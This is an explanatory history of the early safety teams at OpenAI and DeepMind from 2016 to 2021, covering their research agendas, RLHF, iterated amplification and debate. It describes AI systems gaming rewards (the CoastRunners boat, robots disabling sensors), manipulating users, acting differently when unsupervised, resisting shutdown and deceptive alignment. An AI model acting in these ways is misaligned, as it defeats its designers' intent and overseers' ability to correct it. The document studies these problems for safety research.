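# The early safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2016–2021, and their research agendas

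## The two laboratories, their safety groups and the basic concepts

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, especially harm their designers did not intend. Between 2016 and 2021, two of the leading AI laboratories, OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London, each built a small technical safety group. Each group had its own agenda, meaning the safety problems it chose to work on and the methods it used, whether or not it stated them explicitly. OpenAI's group worked mainly on how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily judge, while a separate team studied how neural networks work internally. DeepMind's group came to divide its work into specification, robustness and assurance. At the end of 2020, several OpenAI researchers left to found a third laboratory, Anthropic, taking some of OpenAI's lines of safety research with them.

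### Two laboratories, two small groups

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) named Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and reported pledges of $1 billion. It expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Six months later, OpenAI (2016) described its mission as building safe AI and spreading the benefits widely. It also published four technical goals, none of which was a safety project: a metric of progress, a household robot, an agent that understands language, and a single agent that could play many different games.

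Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016. He had trained as a physicist, worked on speech recognition at Baidu and on AI at Google, and just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that recast worries about advanced AI as problems in ordinary machine learning. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had tried and failed to recruit him for the founding team in 2015, according to a Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished in 2026. A year after joining, Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the safety team was then "myself and Paul Christiano", with a third person due within weeks. OpenAI had about 55 staff at the time. Christiano was a co-author of "Concrete Problems" and had written at length about AI alignment on his personal blog. Geoffrey Irving was another early member. Christiano recalled in *AMA*,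 a question-and-answer session in April 2021, that he ended up managing the alignment team because Irving left.

Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with catastrophic risks, also pushed OpenAI towards safety work. It recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI in general. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

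DeepMind was older and much larger than OpenAI. Business Insider reported that Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The company employed around 400 people when NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* profiled its chief scientist, the co-founder most closely associated with safety. DeepMind does not seem to have announced the start of its safety group. Business Insider reported that Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined the group, but could not establish when it had formed. Some safety research was under way by June 2016, when Laurent Orseau co-wrote a paper on agents that do not learn to resist interruption. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* lists the paper under its popular name, the "big red button".

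The DeepMind recruits leaned towards theory. Legg and Leike had both written their doctorates with Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run. Tom Everitt, another member, was working with Hutter at the Australian National University. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), in which the group first set out a broad collection of safety problems, had eight authors, including Legg, Orseau and Everitt. Judging by that list, which is only a rough guide to staffing, the group was a handful of people in a company of hundreds.

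The groups also published a joint paper in June 2017 on teaching an agent a goal through human judgements. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown of OpenAI wrote it with Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic of DeepMind.

### The basic concepts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one, engineers repeatedly feed it data, measure the error in its output, and change each weight slightly to reduce that error. They don't write the resulting program by hand, so they can't simply read off its rules. The network also isn't guaranteed to behave well on inputs unlike its training data. Amodei gave Wiblin the example of a speech recogniser trained on 10,000 hours of American speech, which does very well for Americans but terribly for a speaker with a British or Indian accent.

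Reinforcement learning is a way of training by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot or a player in a video game, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The cycle then repeats. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and the reward function, written $R$, is the formula that determines the reward. Training adjusts the policy to maximize, on average, the total reward over an episode, $R(s_1,a_1) + R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$, where $s$ is a state and $a$ an action.

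What the agent learns then depends on $R$. The standard example from this period is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), where Amodei and Jack Clark described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. Instead, the agent steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

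The agent had learned an excellent policy for the reward it was given. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective without doing what the designers intended. Leike and colleagues made the gap between objective and intention explicit by rebuilding the race on a small grid with two functions. The agent receives $R$, which gives 3 points whenever the boat enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The agent never observes the second function, $R^*$, which measures clockwise progress around the track. A boat that shuffles back and forth over one arrow tile gets as much $R$ as a boat that sails properly, but makes no progress on $R^*$. Outside a toy problem, nobody can write down $R^*$, which exists only as what the designer would want.

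Banning behaviour that looks strange to people would not solve this. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike compared the boat with AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, a brilliant move that no human would have played. Both systems acted strangely, but AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which was what its designers wanted.

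Amodei and Clark listed possible remedies, including imitating human players and asking people to evaluate the agent's behaviour. The 2017 joint paper developed the second idea. A person compares pairs of short video clips, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which behaviour people will prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to score highly on those predictions. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It does not fully solve the problem, because the reward model can be wrong. Leike told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that when people stopped giving feedback during training, the agent sometimes drifted into situations the reward model had not been trained on and collected high predicted rewards for behaviour nobody had asked for.

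A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Trained on enough writing, it can continue a story or answer a question. It is also a policy, where the observation is the text so far and the action is the next piece. Fine-tuning means training such a model further, on a smaller set of examples or against a reward, to change how it behaves. Text has no built-in score, so the reward often has to come from human judgement. People lack the time to rate every output, and they cannot assess some outputs without help, such as a summary of a book they have not read. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI under these conditions.

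Leike defined the agent alignment problem as creating agents that act as the user intends. Safety is a broader term that also covers accidents, attacks on a system, and the ability to switch it off. Members of both groups were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but they experimented on the far weaker systems they had.

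### Timeline, 2016–2021

| Date | Laboratory | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Google, OpenAI and universities | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appears |
| June 2016 | DeepMind | Orseau's paper on safely interruptible agents |
| July 2016 | OpenAI | Amodei joins |
| Dec 2016 | OpenAI | Amodei and Clark describe the boat race |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy publishes its $30 million grant |
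| June 2017 | Both | Joint paper on learning from human preferences |
| Nov 2017 | DeepMind | *AI Safety Gridworlds* |
| 2018 | OpenAI | Amodei moves from leading safety to directing research |
| May 2018 | OpenAI | Proposal to train AI systems by debate |
| Sept 2018 | DeepMind | Safety blog opens with the three-part scheme |
| Oct 2018 | OpenAI | First experiments on iterated amplification |
| Nov 2018 | DeepMind | Agenda for recursive reward modeling |
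| Feb 2019 | OpenAI | Staged release of the language model GPT-2 begins |
| Sept 2019 | OpenAI | Human feedback applied to fine-tuning language models |
| Dec 2019 | DeepMind | Leike describes three subteams: incentive theory, agent analysis, agent alignment |
| March 2020 | OpenAI | Chris Olah's Clarity team begins publishing on circuits inside networks |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 |
| Sept 2020 | OpenAI | Summaries trained with human feedback, work of the Reflection team (later the Alignment team) |
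| Dec 2020 | OpenAI | Announcement that Amodei and a handful of colleagues are leaving |
| Early 2021 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Christiano leaves OpenAI; Leike moves from DeepMind to lead alignment there |
| 2021 | New organisations | Anthropic and Christiano's Alignment Research Center start work |

### Why the division of the problem matters

Making AI safe is too large a task for anyone to work on whole, so a group has to divide it into smaller problems, and its choice of problems affects whom it hires. Amodei had found the existing discussion of AI risk too abstract to act on and wanted problems that researchers could test on current systems, which required people who could build such systems. Amodei advised Wiblin's listeners to take a doctorate in machine learning and to test their aptitude by quickly reimplementing models from recent papers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute,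 an older non-profit, needed mathematicians because its agenda was built on decision theory and the logic of self-reference. Leike moved from the theory of ideal agents to experiments once deep reinforcement learning had begun to succeed and theory was of little help in understanding it.

The split also determines what counts as progress. Some of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI finally saw what safety work could look like when they read the early papers, while others saw ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to AGI. Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team at DeepMind, rejected the split. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared making AI robust to keeping a bridge standing, a job that nobody leaves to a few specialists. His view implies that a good deal of mainstream research is safety research, whereas the doubts at OpenAI imply that some work labeled as safety was not.

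*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) compared the problem lists of nine groups and agendas. "Concrete Problems", which the review listed under OpenAI, and DeepMind's *Gridworlds* both covered exploring without causing damage, coping with unfamiliar conditions, avoiding side effects, and handling a faulty reward. Only the OpenAI list included scalable oversight, and only DeepMind's included interruption, self-modification and hostile opponents. Leike and colleagues explained that they had left out oversight, along with interpretability and problems involving several agents, because these were harder to express as a grid of cells, not because they thought oversight unimportant. The review also identified problems that had received comparatively little attention from anyone, such as an AI system creating subsidiary agents that keep running after people shut down the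 original.

### Kinds of evidence

A written agenda is good evidence of what a group meant to do, but not of what it did. Experiments give stronger evidence, but only about the setting tested, and a method that works on a ten-by-ten grid may fail in a warehouse. Studies of trained networks can establish how one computation works in one network while leaving most of that network unexplained. Released systems put methods in front of real users, though companies release products for commercial reasons as well as to learn about safety. Staffing records show who worked where and when, but seldom why. The reasons have to come from testimony, and the friendships, rivalries and reputations of the people who give it may affect what they say. Christiano, for example, wrote that early 2021 had felt like a good moment to hand over the team, then added that "this might have been a rationalization". Publication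 records are reliable for dates and collaborators, but they omit work that a laboratory kept private, and the order of names on a paper is a rough guide to who had the idea.

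## The published agendas and how each divided the problem

OpenAI's best-known early safety agenda came mostly from outside OpenAI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) described five research problems. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané then worked at Google Brain, a research group at Google separate from DeepMind. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Only John Schulman listed OpenAI as his employer, although Christiano did a small part of his work on the paper there. The literature review that listed the paper under OpenAI was in effect classifying it by where its ideas went, since Amodei moved there within weeks and Olah followed. Legg, Orseau and Krakovna, who later co-wrote DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, gave detailed feedback on the paper, so the two laboratories' lists of problems are not independent.

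### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. Much of the public discussion at the time concerned superintelligent machines with the wrong goal. Amodei and his co-authors thought that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that these tended to produce imprecise speculation. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, gave the same reason when he announced the paper for Google. This approach suited the mood of the field. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, introducing an interview with Amodei that August, recalled that researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI had often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues.

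"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups its problems by where in the design process they arise, and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this a negative side effect. The designer could subtract reward for broken vases, but nobody can list everything else in an office that a robot can damage, such as walls and sockets. Amodei and colleagues looked instead for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest version penalizes $d(s_i, s_0)$, the distance between the present state and the initial one, but it would make the robot resist every change, including changes made by people. A better version compares the future under the robot's policy with the future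 under a passive policy, $\pi_{null}$, in which the robot does nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designer represents the world and measures distance, which can determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant or always changing.

The other way to get the objective wrong is reward hacking, a term the paper uses for both specification gaming and tampering with the reward signal. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can disable its own vision. Amodei and his co-authors argued that such failures have general causes beyond careless design. One cause is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that normally tracks a goal may stop tracking it once somebody optimizes for the measure. For example, an office may usually be cleaner when the robot uses more bleach, but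 if the designer rewards bleach use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the term scalable oversight for the problem of training an agent when the designer can evaluate the true objective only occasionally. For an office-cleaning robot, that objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to obtain, such as visible dirt. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a stray phone, but it can ask people only occasionally whether they have lost anything. The paper proposed studying this with semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on a small fraction of episodes, perhaps a random 10 percent, but researchers judge it on all of them. To do well, the agent must work out which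 of the easier signals predict the reward and when they stop doing so.

Finally, a system with a correct objective may still behave badly because of what it has or hasn't learned. Safe exploration is the problem of trying things out without causing a disaster. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. What the robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

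Engineers train a model on inputs from a distribution $p_0$ and deploy it on a different distribution, $p^*$. They want it to perform well on $p^*$ most of the time, and to detect when it is performing badly. If the mix of inputs has changed but the right answer for each input has not, they can correct for the change by weighting each training example $x$ by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. When the two distributions are far apart, however, these weights vary so much that the resulting estimate of performance on $p^*$ becomes useless. The assumption that the right answers have stayed the same is also untestable, so the method can fail without anyone noticing.

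"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a first experiment for each problem. For side effects, it proposed testing whether an agent in a simulated room full of vases would avoid them without being told to, with the vases rearranged every episode. For distributional shift, it proposed building a speech recogniser that can detect its own uncertainty about noisy or accented speech.

### DeepMind's scheme: two parts, then three

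*Gridworlds*, published by Leike and colleagues in November 2017, divided the problems differently, by whether the reward the agent receives, $R$, is the same as the hidden measure of what the designers want, $R^*$. A problem is one of specification if the two differ, and one of robustness if they are identical and the agent still struggles. The paper's four specification problems are interruption, side effects, reward gaming, and agents that behave differently when no supervisor is present. Its four robustness problems are self-modification, distributional shift, adversaries, and safe exploration.

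Leike and his co-authors argued for giving specification problems higher priority than robustness problems. Any agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because it collects more reward as it becomes more robust, but a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault. The argument is weaker for an agent that has finished training, because nothing then pushes its policy towards higher reward. In their own test of distributional shift, for example, the agent trains on one map and is then placed on a slightly different one, where it can no longer learn from falling into the lava.

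The paper also warned that tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there isn't one, and that trust in a system would require other techniques, such as interpretability and formal verification. Within a year DeepMind had added a third category, assurance, which could include some of this work. On 27 September 2018 its safety researchers opened a blog with a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, quoted their view that the three areas were broad enough to be useful for sorting current and future research, and their statement that their views would "inevitably evolve". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also used these categories in an introductory brief. It defined specification as matching the system's behaviour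 to its designers' intentions, robustness as continuing to operate within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance as making a system easy for its human operators to analyse and understand. DeepMind's idea of assurance also included control, such as the ability to switch a system off.

Ortega and Maini distinguished three versions of a system's objective:

- The **ideal specification** is what the designer wants.
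- The **design specification** is what the designer actually implements, such as a reward function.
- The **revealed specification** is the objective that best describes what the finished system does.

In the boat race, the ideal specification was to finish quickly and the design specification was to score points. The revealed specification was also to score points, since the agent did what its reward encouraged. The failure therefore came entirely from the gap between the ideal and design specifications. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses "misspecification" only for this gap.

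An agent's behaviour can also differ from its design. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls one version of this the reward-result gap, which is the difference between the reward model that trained an agent and the reward function that researchers infer it seems to be maximizing. When the two differ, the agent has not learned what its designers tried to teach, perhaps because it explored too little or its training stalled early.

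Ortega and Maini took their examples from video games and gridworlds, while *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) restated their categories with a household robot. A vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever, which is a specification problem. It might break a vase because it has never encountered one and doesn't know it is fragile, which is a robustness problem. Assurance concerns whether people can interpret its policy and turn it off easily and safely.

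The broken vase falls under a different category here. In "Concrete Problems" the robot broke it because the objective gave no weight to vases, and in this version because the robot did not understand them. The same accident can therefore belong under either heading, depending on its cause, which can't be determined from the damage alone. Shutdown problems are also classified differently across the papers. *Gridworlds* treats interruption as a specification problem, *Open Questions* puts safe shutdown under assurance, and DeepMind's reward-modeling agenda of November 2018 lists off-switch problems under specification again. Both placements make sense, because an agent's incentive to resist shutdown comes from its objective, while a working switch is a means of control.

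### The two schemes side by side

The table places the five problems of "Concrete Problems" in DeepMind's scheme. Four placements follow *Gridworlds*, which assigned those problems to specification or robustness before the scheme included assurance.

| Problem in "Concrete Problems" | Source of failure | Place in DeepMind's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Wrong objective | Specification |
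| Reward hacking | Wrong objective | Specification |
| Scalable oversight | Objective too costly to check often | No separate place; closest to specification |
| Safe exploration | Bad behaviour during learning | Robustness |
| Distributional shift | Bad behaviour during learning | Robustness |
| No equivalent; transparency appears as a related topic | – | Assurance |

The schemes classify four of the problems the same way because they use nearly the same distinction. "Concrete Problems" separates cases where the objective is wrong from cases where it is correct but the system fails to pursue it well, which is close to asking whether $R$ equals $R^*$.

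Scalable oversight fits badly because it depends on an assumption that *Gridworlds* does not make. In "Concrete Problems" the designer can consult the true objective, but only a limited number of times, and the research question is how to use those consultations. *Gridworlds* assumes that in real tasks $R^*$ is inaccessible to the designer as well as to the agent. Without any consultations to allocate, the problem reduces to a difference between $R$ and $R^*$.

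DeepMind worked on oversight as a means of solving specification. Under its reward-modeling agenda, AI assistants would help people judge difficult tasks, and those people's feedback would train a better reward model. Leike and colleagues hoped that a good enough reward model would make all the design specification problems disappear. At OpenAI, oversight became a research programme of its own, which produced the proposals for amplification and debate.

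"Concrete Problems" has no category for assurance, though parts of it appear under other headings. One proposed remedy for reward hacking is a "trip wire", a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and that sets off an alarm if exploited. A model that can detect when it is performing badly under distributional shift would also be easier for its operators to monitor. How people can understand what a complicated system is doing gets only one line, in a list of related topics that includes privacy and fairness, although Olah, one of the paper's two lead authors, devoted a whole team at OpenAI to the subject. A later scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues gave monitoring its own heading. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes that scheme as wider in scope than "Concrete Problems", partly for this reason and partly because it includes the safety of the setting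 in which people use a system.

### What both schemes leave thin

Neither scheme covers in much depth systems that form goals of their own. A network trained on one objective may come to pursue a different one, and the difference may not show until conditions change. Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in 2019 and named the worst case deceptive alignment, in which the system behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Researchers call the task of preventing such mismatches inner alignment. "Concrete Problems" has no category for them. When its systems fail under a correct objective, the cause is poor data or an inadequate model, never competent pursuit of another goal. DeepMind's scheme had more room for them, since a revealed specification can differ from the design. The nearest example in *Gridworlds* is the environment in which an agent takes a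 forbidden shortcut when its supervisor is away, but the fault there is in the reward, which punishes the shortcut only when the supervisor is present. By 2021 Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind were discussing inner alignment separately from misspecification.

"Concrete Problems" had suggested that systems which only produce output for people to read or hear have less potential for harm than those that control machinery. Kenton and his co-authors, who included Geoffrey Irving, by then at DeepMind, replied that a system confined to text could still deceive and manipulate people.

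Misuse gets even less attention. "Concrete Problems" mentions it in the same list as transparency, and the adversaries in *Gridworlds* attack the agent rather than use it to attack others. Kenton and colleagues explicitly excluded malicious use. Neither list of problems includes race dynamics, in which competing developers cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind. The reward-modeling agenda comes close to the subject by requiring that aligned agents cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody has a reason to build unaligned ones. It covers only one agent serving one user and sets aside the question of whose preferences should count.

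Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, complained that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed at length the possibility that AI might end human existence. They compared their own agenda with five earlier ones, including "Concrete Problems" and DeepMind's reward-modeling agenda, which Krueger had helped to write as an intern. Their list of dangers included unsafe development races and the deliberate release of destructive systems. They suggested that researchers had not written more about the subject because computer scientists had no tradition of discussing the harm their work might do, its association with science fiction put academics off, and most of the relevant research also applied to smaller problems, which made more concrete examples.

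The complaint is accurate about what the agendas discuss, but less so about what motivated them. Leike and colleagues said they chose their problems with very powerful agents in mind, including artificial general intelligence. Critch and Krueger also accepted the main argument for leaving out extreme scenarios, writing that Amodei and his co-authors "rightly argue" that accidents can be discussed without them, since AI safety should cover harms of every size. There is also a practical reason to leave out races between companies. A researcher can test whether an agent avoids vases but can't reproduce a race in a laboratory, and the remedies lie largely with governments and agreements between firms.

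The remaining disagreement is about whether solutions for current systems will also work on far more capable ones. If a method that stops a robot from breaking vases also restrains a far more capable system, its inventors didn't need to mention extinction. Critch and Krueger worried about methods that work on current systems but fail on stronger ones, and give people false confidence in the meantime. An agenda that never describes the extreme case gives readers little help in spotting such methods.

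Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, criticised the framework from the opposite direction, as too narrow for the accidents that were already happening. They compared three of the five problems with real cases. In one, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did, and American accident investigators blamed the company's inadequate safety culture. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could override the car at any moment but relied on it too heavily to react in time.

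These cases fit the original categories only loosely. Raji and Dobbe filed the Uber crash under safe exploration, although a car that misses a pedestrian in an unexpected place is at least as good an example of distributional shift. Their main point holds under either label. Both vehicles had a human safeguard of the kind that technical researchers try to design, and it failed because of how people and organisations used it. "Concrete Problems" classifies failures by where in the design process things went wrong, so its categories don't cover management failures such as never checking.

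These omissions are weaker evidence about priorities than they seem, because an agenda shows only what a group said it would do. "Concrete Problems" had six authors at four institutions, and no single team had committed to carrying it out. "Gridworlds" left out scalable oversight for practical reasons, and a year later its lead author, Jan Leike, made helping human evaluators central to DeepMind's reward-modeling agenda.

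DeepMind has since changed its categories. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four kinds of risk: misuse by a person who intends harm, misalignment in a system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent, mistakes that a system makes unknowingly, and structural risks that arise among many people, organisations or systems when no single one is at fault. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes and think structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which a single developer cannot easily create.

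## Proposals for supervising work that people cannot judge

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed scalable oversight as one of five problems. From 2017, OpenAI's safety researchers organized most of their work around it because of a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that OpenAI and DeepMind published together that June. A system trained this way learns people's mistakes along with their correct judgments. If people approve of a wrong answer because it looks right, training will produce more answers that look right, whether or not they are.

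Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, ranked tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a backflip by an oddly built simulated robot, but they can easily recognise when these are done well, so human feedback is enough. A third kind of task is harder still, because a person can study the finished work and not know whether it is good. The work may be too complicated to follow, or its flaw too subtle to notice. Irving and his co-authors also thought it difficult to repair a system's incentives after training, so better judgements were needed during training.

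*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale". One example is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. An AI system could learn to imitate human judgements of the designs, but those may be far from the best. It could instead learn from how real transit systems turn out, but each result takes ten years. In such cases, developers often use a measurable substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, which a capable agent could raise by manipulating the users.

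Christiano thought these methods might have to control "prosaic" AI, meaning advanced AI built with known methods and without any fundamental discovery about the nature of intelligence. In an essay in his series *Iterated Amplification* (2018), he wrote that such AI was conceivable, and that building it would not necessarily teach anyone how to align it. If advanced AI were prosaic, researchers could start work immediately on the kind of networks they already had. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that prosaic AI would be less hard to align than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believed, and gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers could solve AI safety on paper in advance. However, methods designed for trained networks would lose much of their value if advanced AI were built another way.

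A recruitment notice from autumn 2020, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, shows roughly how much the idea shaped the group's work. The Reflection team, then seven people, said GPT-3 was similar enough to prosaic AGI that they could work on the key problems without "speculative analogies". The team put 60 percent of its effort into tasks too hard for people to evaluate, mainly by training models to summarize more text than the human trainers had time to read. Another 20 percent went to conceptual research on tasks that nobody knew how to oversee and to debates between people. The remaining 20 percent went to applying basic alignment methods to OpenAI's commercial language model service.

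### Iterated amplification

A person with assistants can often answer harder questions than a person alone. Iterated amplification uses this to produce training data. Christiano and colleagues write $H$ for a human expert, $X$ for the AI system in training, and $\operatorname{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the expert working with several copies of $X$. The system learns to imitate the whole team, which makes it a better assistant, and a team with better assistants gives better answers to imitate. Four processes run in parallel:

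1. The expert receives a question $Q$ and thinks of a subquestion $Q_1$ whose answer would help. A copy of $X$ supplies an answer, $A_1$. After a fixed number of subquestions the expert gives a final answer, $A$, and the trainers record every step.
2. A second network, $H'$, learns from these records to predict which subquestions the expert asks and how the expert combines the answers.
3. $H'$ takes the expert's place and, with help from $X$, answers many more questions.
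4. $X$ learns to produce the final answers directly, without the intermediate steps.

The substitute $H'$ saves human time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning the whole task.

At first $X$ answers at random, but the expert can still answer easy questions alone, and $X$ learns to copy those answers. The expert can then tackle slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and $X$ learns those answers too. Beth Barnes, an OpenAI researcher, told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that a model trained on this second round is imitating a tree of depth two. If every question splits into three, after $n$ rounds $X$ approximates the work of $1 + 3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^{n-1}$ consultations with the expert. For ten rounds that is 29,524 consultations, of which the real expert has carried out only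 a small share.

To compare the transit designs, the expert might ask which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. Copies of $X$ then split these questions further. Usefulness depends on likely ridership, how often the system will be out of service, and which groups of riders each design would serve badly. An estimate of the construction cost depends on what comparable projects cost and how each design differs from them. The designs might run to hundreds of pages, but the expert never has to read them whole, because each subquestion can concern a smaller part. The expert then combines the answers and decides, for example, which risks the city should accept.

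Those last decisions are value judgements, and Christiano and his co-authors hoped that $X$ would learn them while it learned to analyse transit systems. They compared amplification with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which improves by learning to predict the results of its own search through possible moves. The rules of the game determine whether AlphaZero has won, but amplification has no such external check, so its objective is defined only by how the expert splits questions and combines answers.

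The method assumes that an expert can coordinate several copies of $X$ to do better than one copy. Christiano and his co-authors argued that this is less demanding than organizing a human team, because the copies can work one after another, have no careers or rivalries to manage, and need not be efficient. Even if ten copies together perform just 10 percent better than one, $X$ can still improve by learning from them.

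Training discards the tree of subquestions. The finished system answers in one go and may reach its answers quite differently. This makes it faster and lets it consider a problem as a whole, but a person can't check an answer by reading the steps that produced it. The experiments used small algorithmic puzzles, which a hand-written program split into subquestions, so they left open whether people could do the same for a transit system.

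### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. In a debate, two agents see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides who won. The judge might be told to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing. The agents train on this zero-sum game by self-play, in which a network competes against a copy of itself. After training, they can answer questions without debating. To save human time, a separate model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most training debates.

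The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrated it with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one of them has nothing to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the single line of argument that two strong opponents thought would decide the question, not every argument for and against each place. Similarly, a beginner who can't evaluate a professional's Go move can still watch the game to its end and count the score.

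A debate about the transit designs would be similarly narrow. Suppose Alice recommends a tram network and Bob recommends buses. Bob says that Alice's budget leaves out a tunnel. Alice replies that the tunnel is on page 61, and the judge reads that page. The agents may reveal small parts of long documents this way, but the method works only if they cannot falsify what they reveal.

Irving and his co-authors supported the idea with an argument from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A polynomial-time program is one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, which serves as a rough definition of practical. Imagine replacing the human judge with such a program, $H$, which reads a statement and outputs true or false. The problems it can handle depend on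 who helps it:

- Working alone, it computes $H(q)$ for a question $q$ and can solve the problems in the class **P**.
- With one agent that supplies evidence $x$, it can check whether $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$, meaning that some evidence makes the statement true. These problems form the class **NP**. A round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once may take exponentially long to find, but anyone can check one quickly.
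- With two agents and one reply, it can decide whether $\exists x\,\forall y.\,H(q,x,y)$, meaning that Alice has an argument $x$ that survives every possible reply $y$ from Bob.
- If the number of turns can grow as a power of the size of the question, it can decide every problem in **PSPACE**, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

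The last step follows from a standard theorem that any yes-or-no question in PSPACE is equivalent to a formula in which "there exists" and "for all" alternate a polynomial number of times, followed by a check that $H$ can carry out. Alice chooses the values after each "there exists" and Bob chooses those after each "for all". Alice can win whatever Bob does if the formula is true, and Bob can win whatever Alice does if it is false. So when both play optimally, the winner reveals the answer.

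In a dispute over a count of prime numbers, for example, the judge has to check only one number. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below $2^{40}$, which is about 1.1 trillion. The judge could never count them all, but can test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts is false, and Bob says which. She then has to split that half in the same way, and so on. After 40 splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests.

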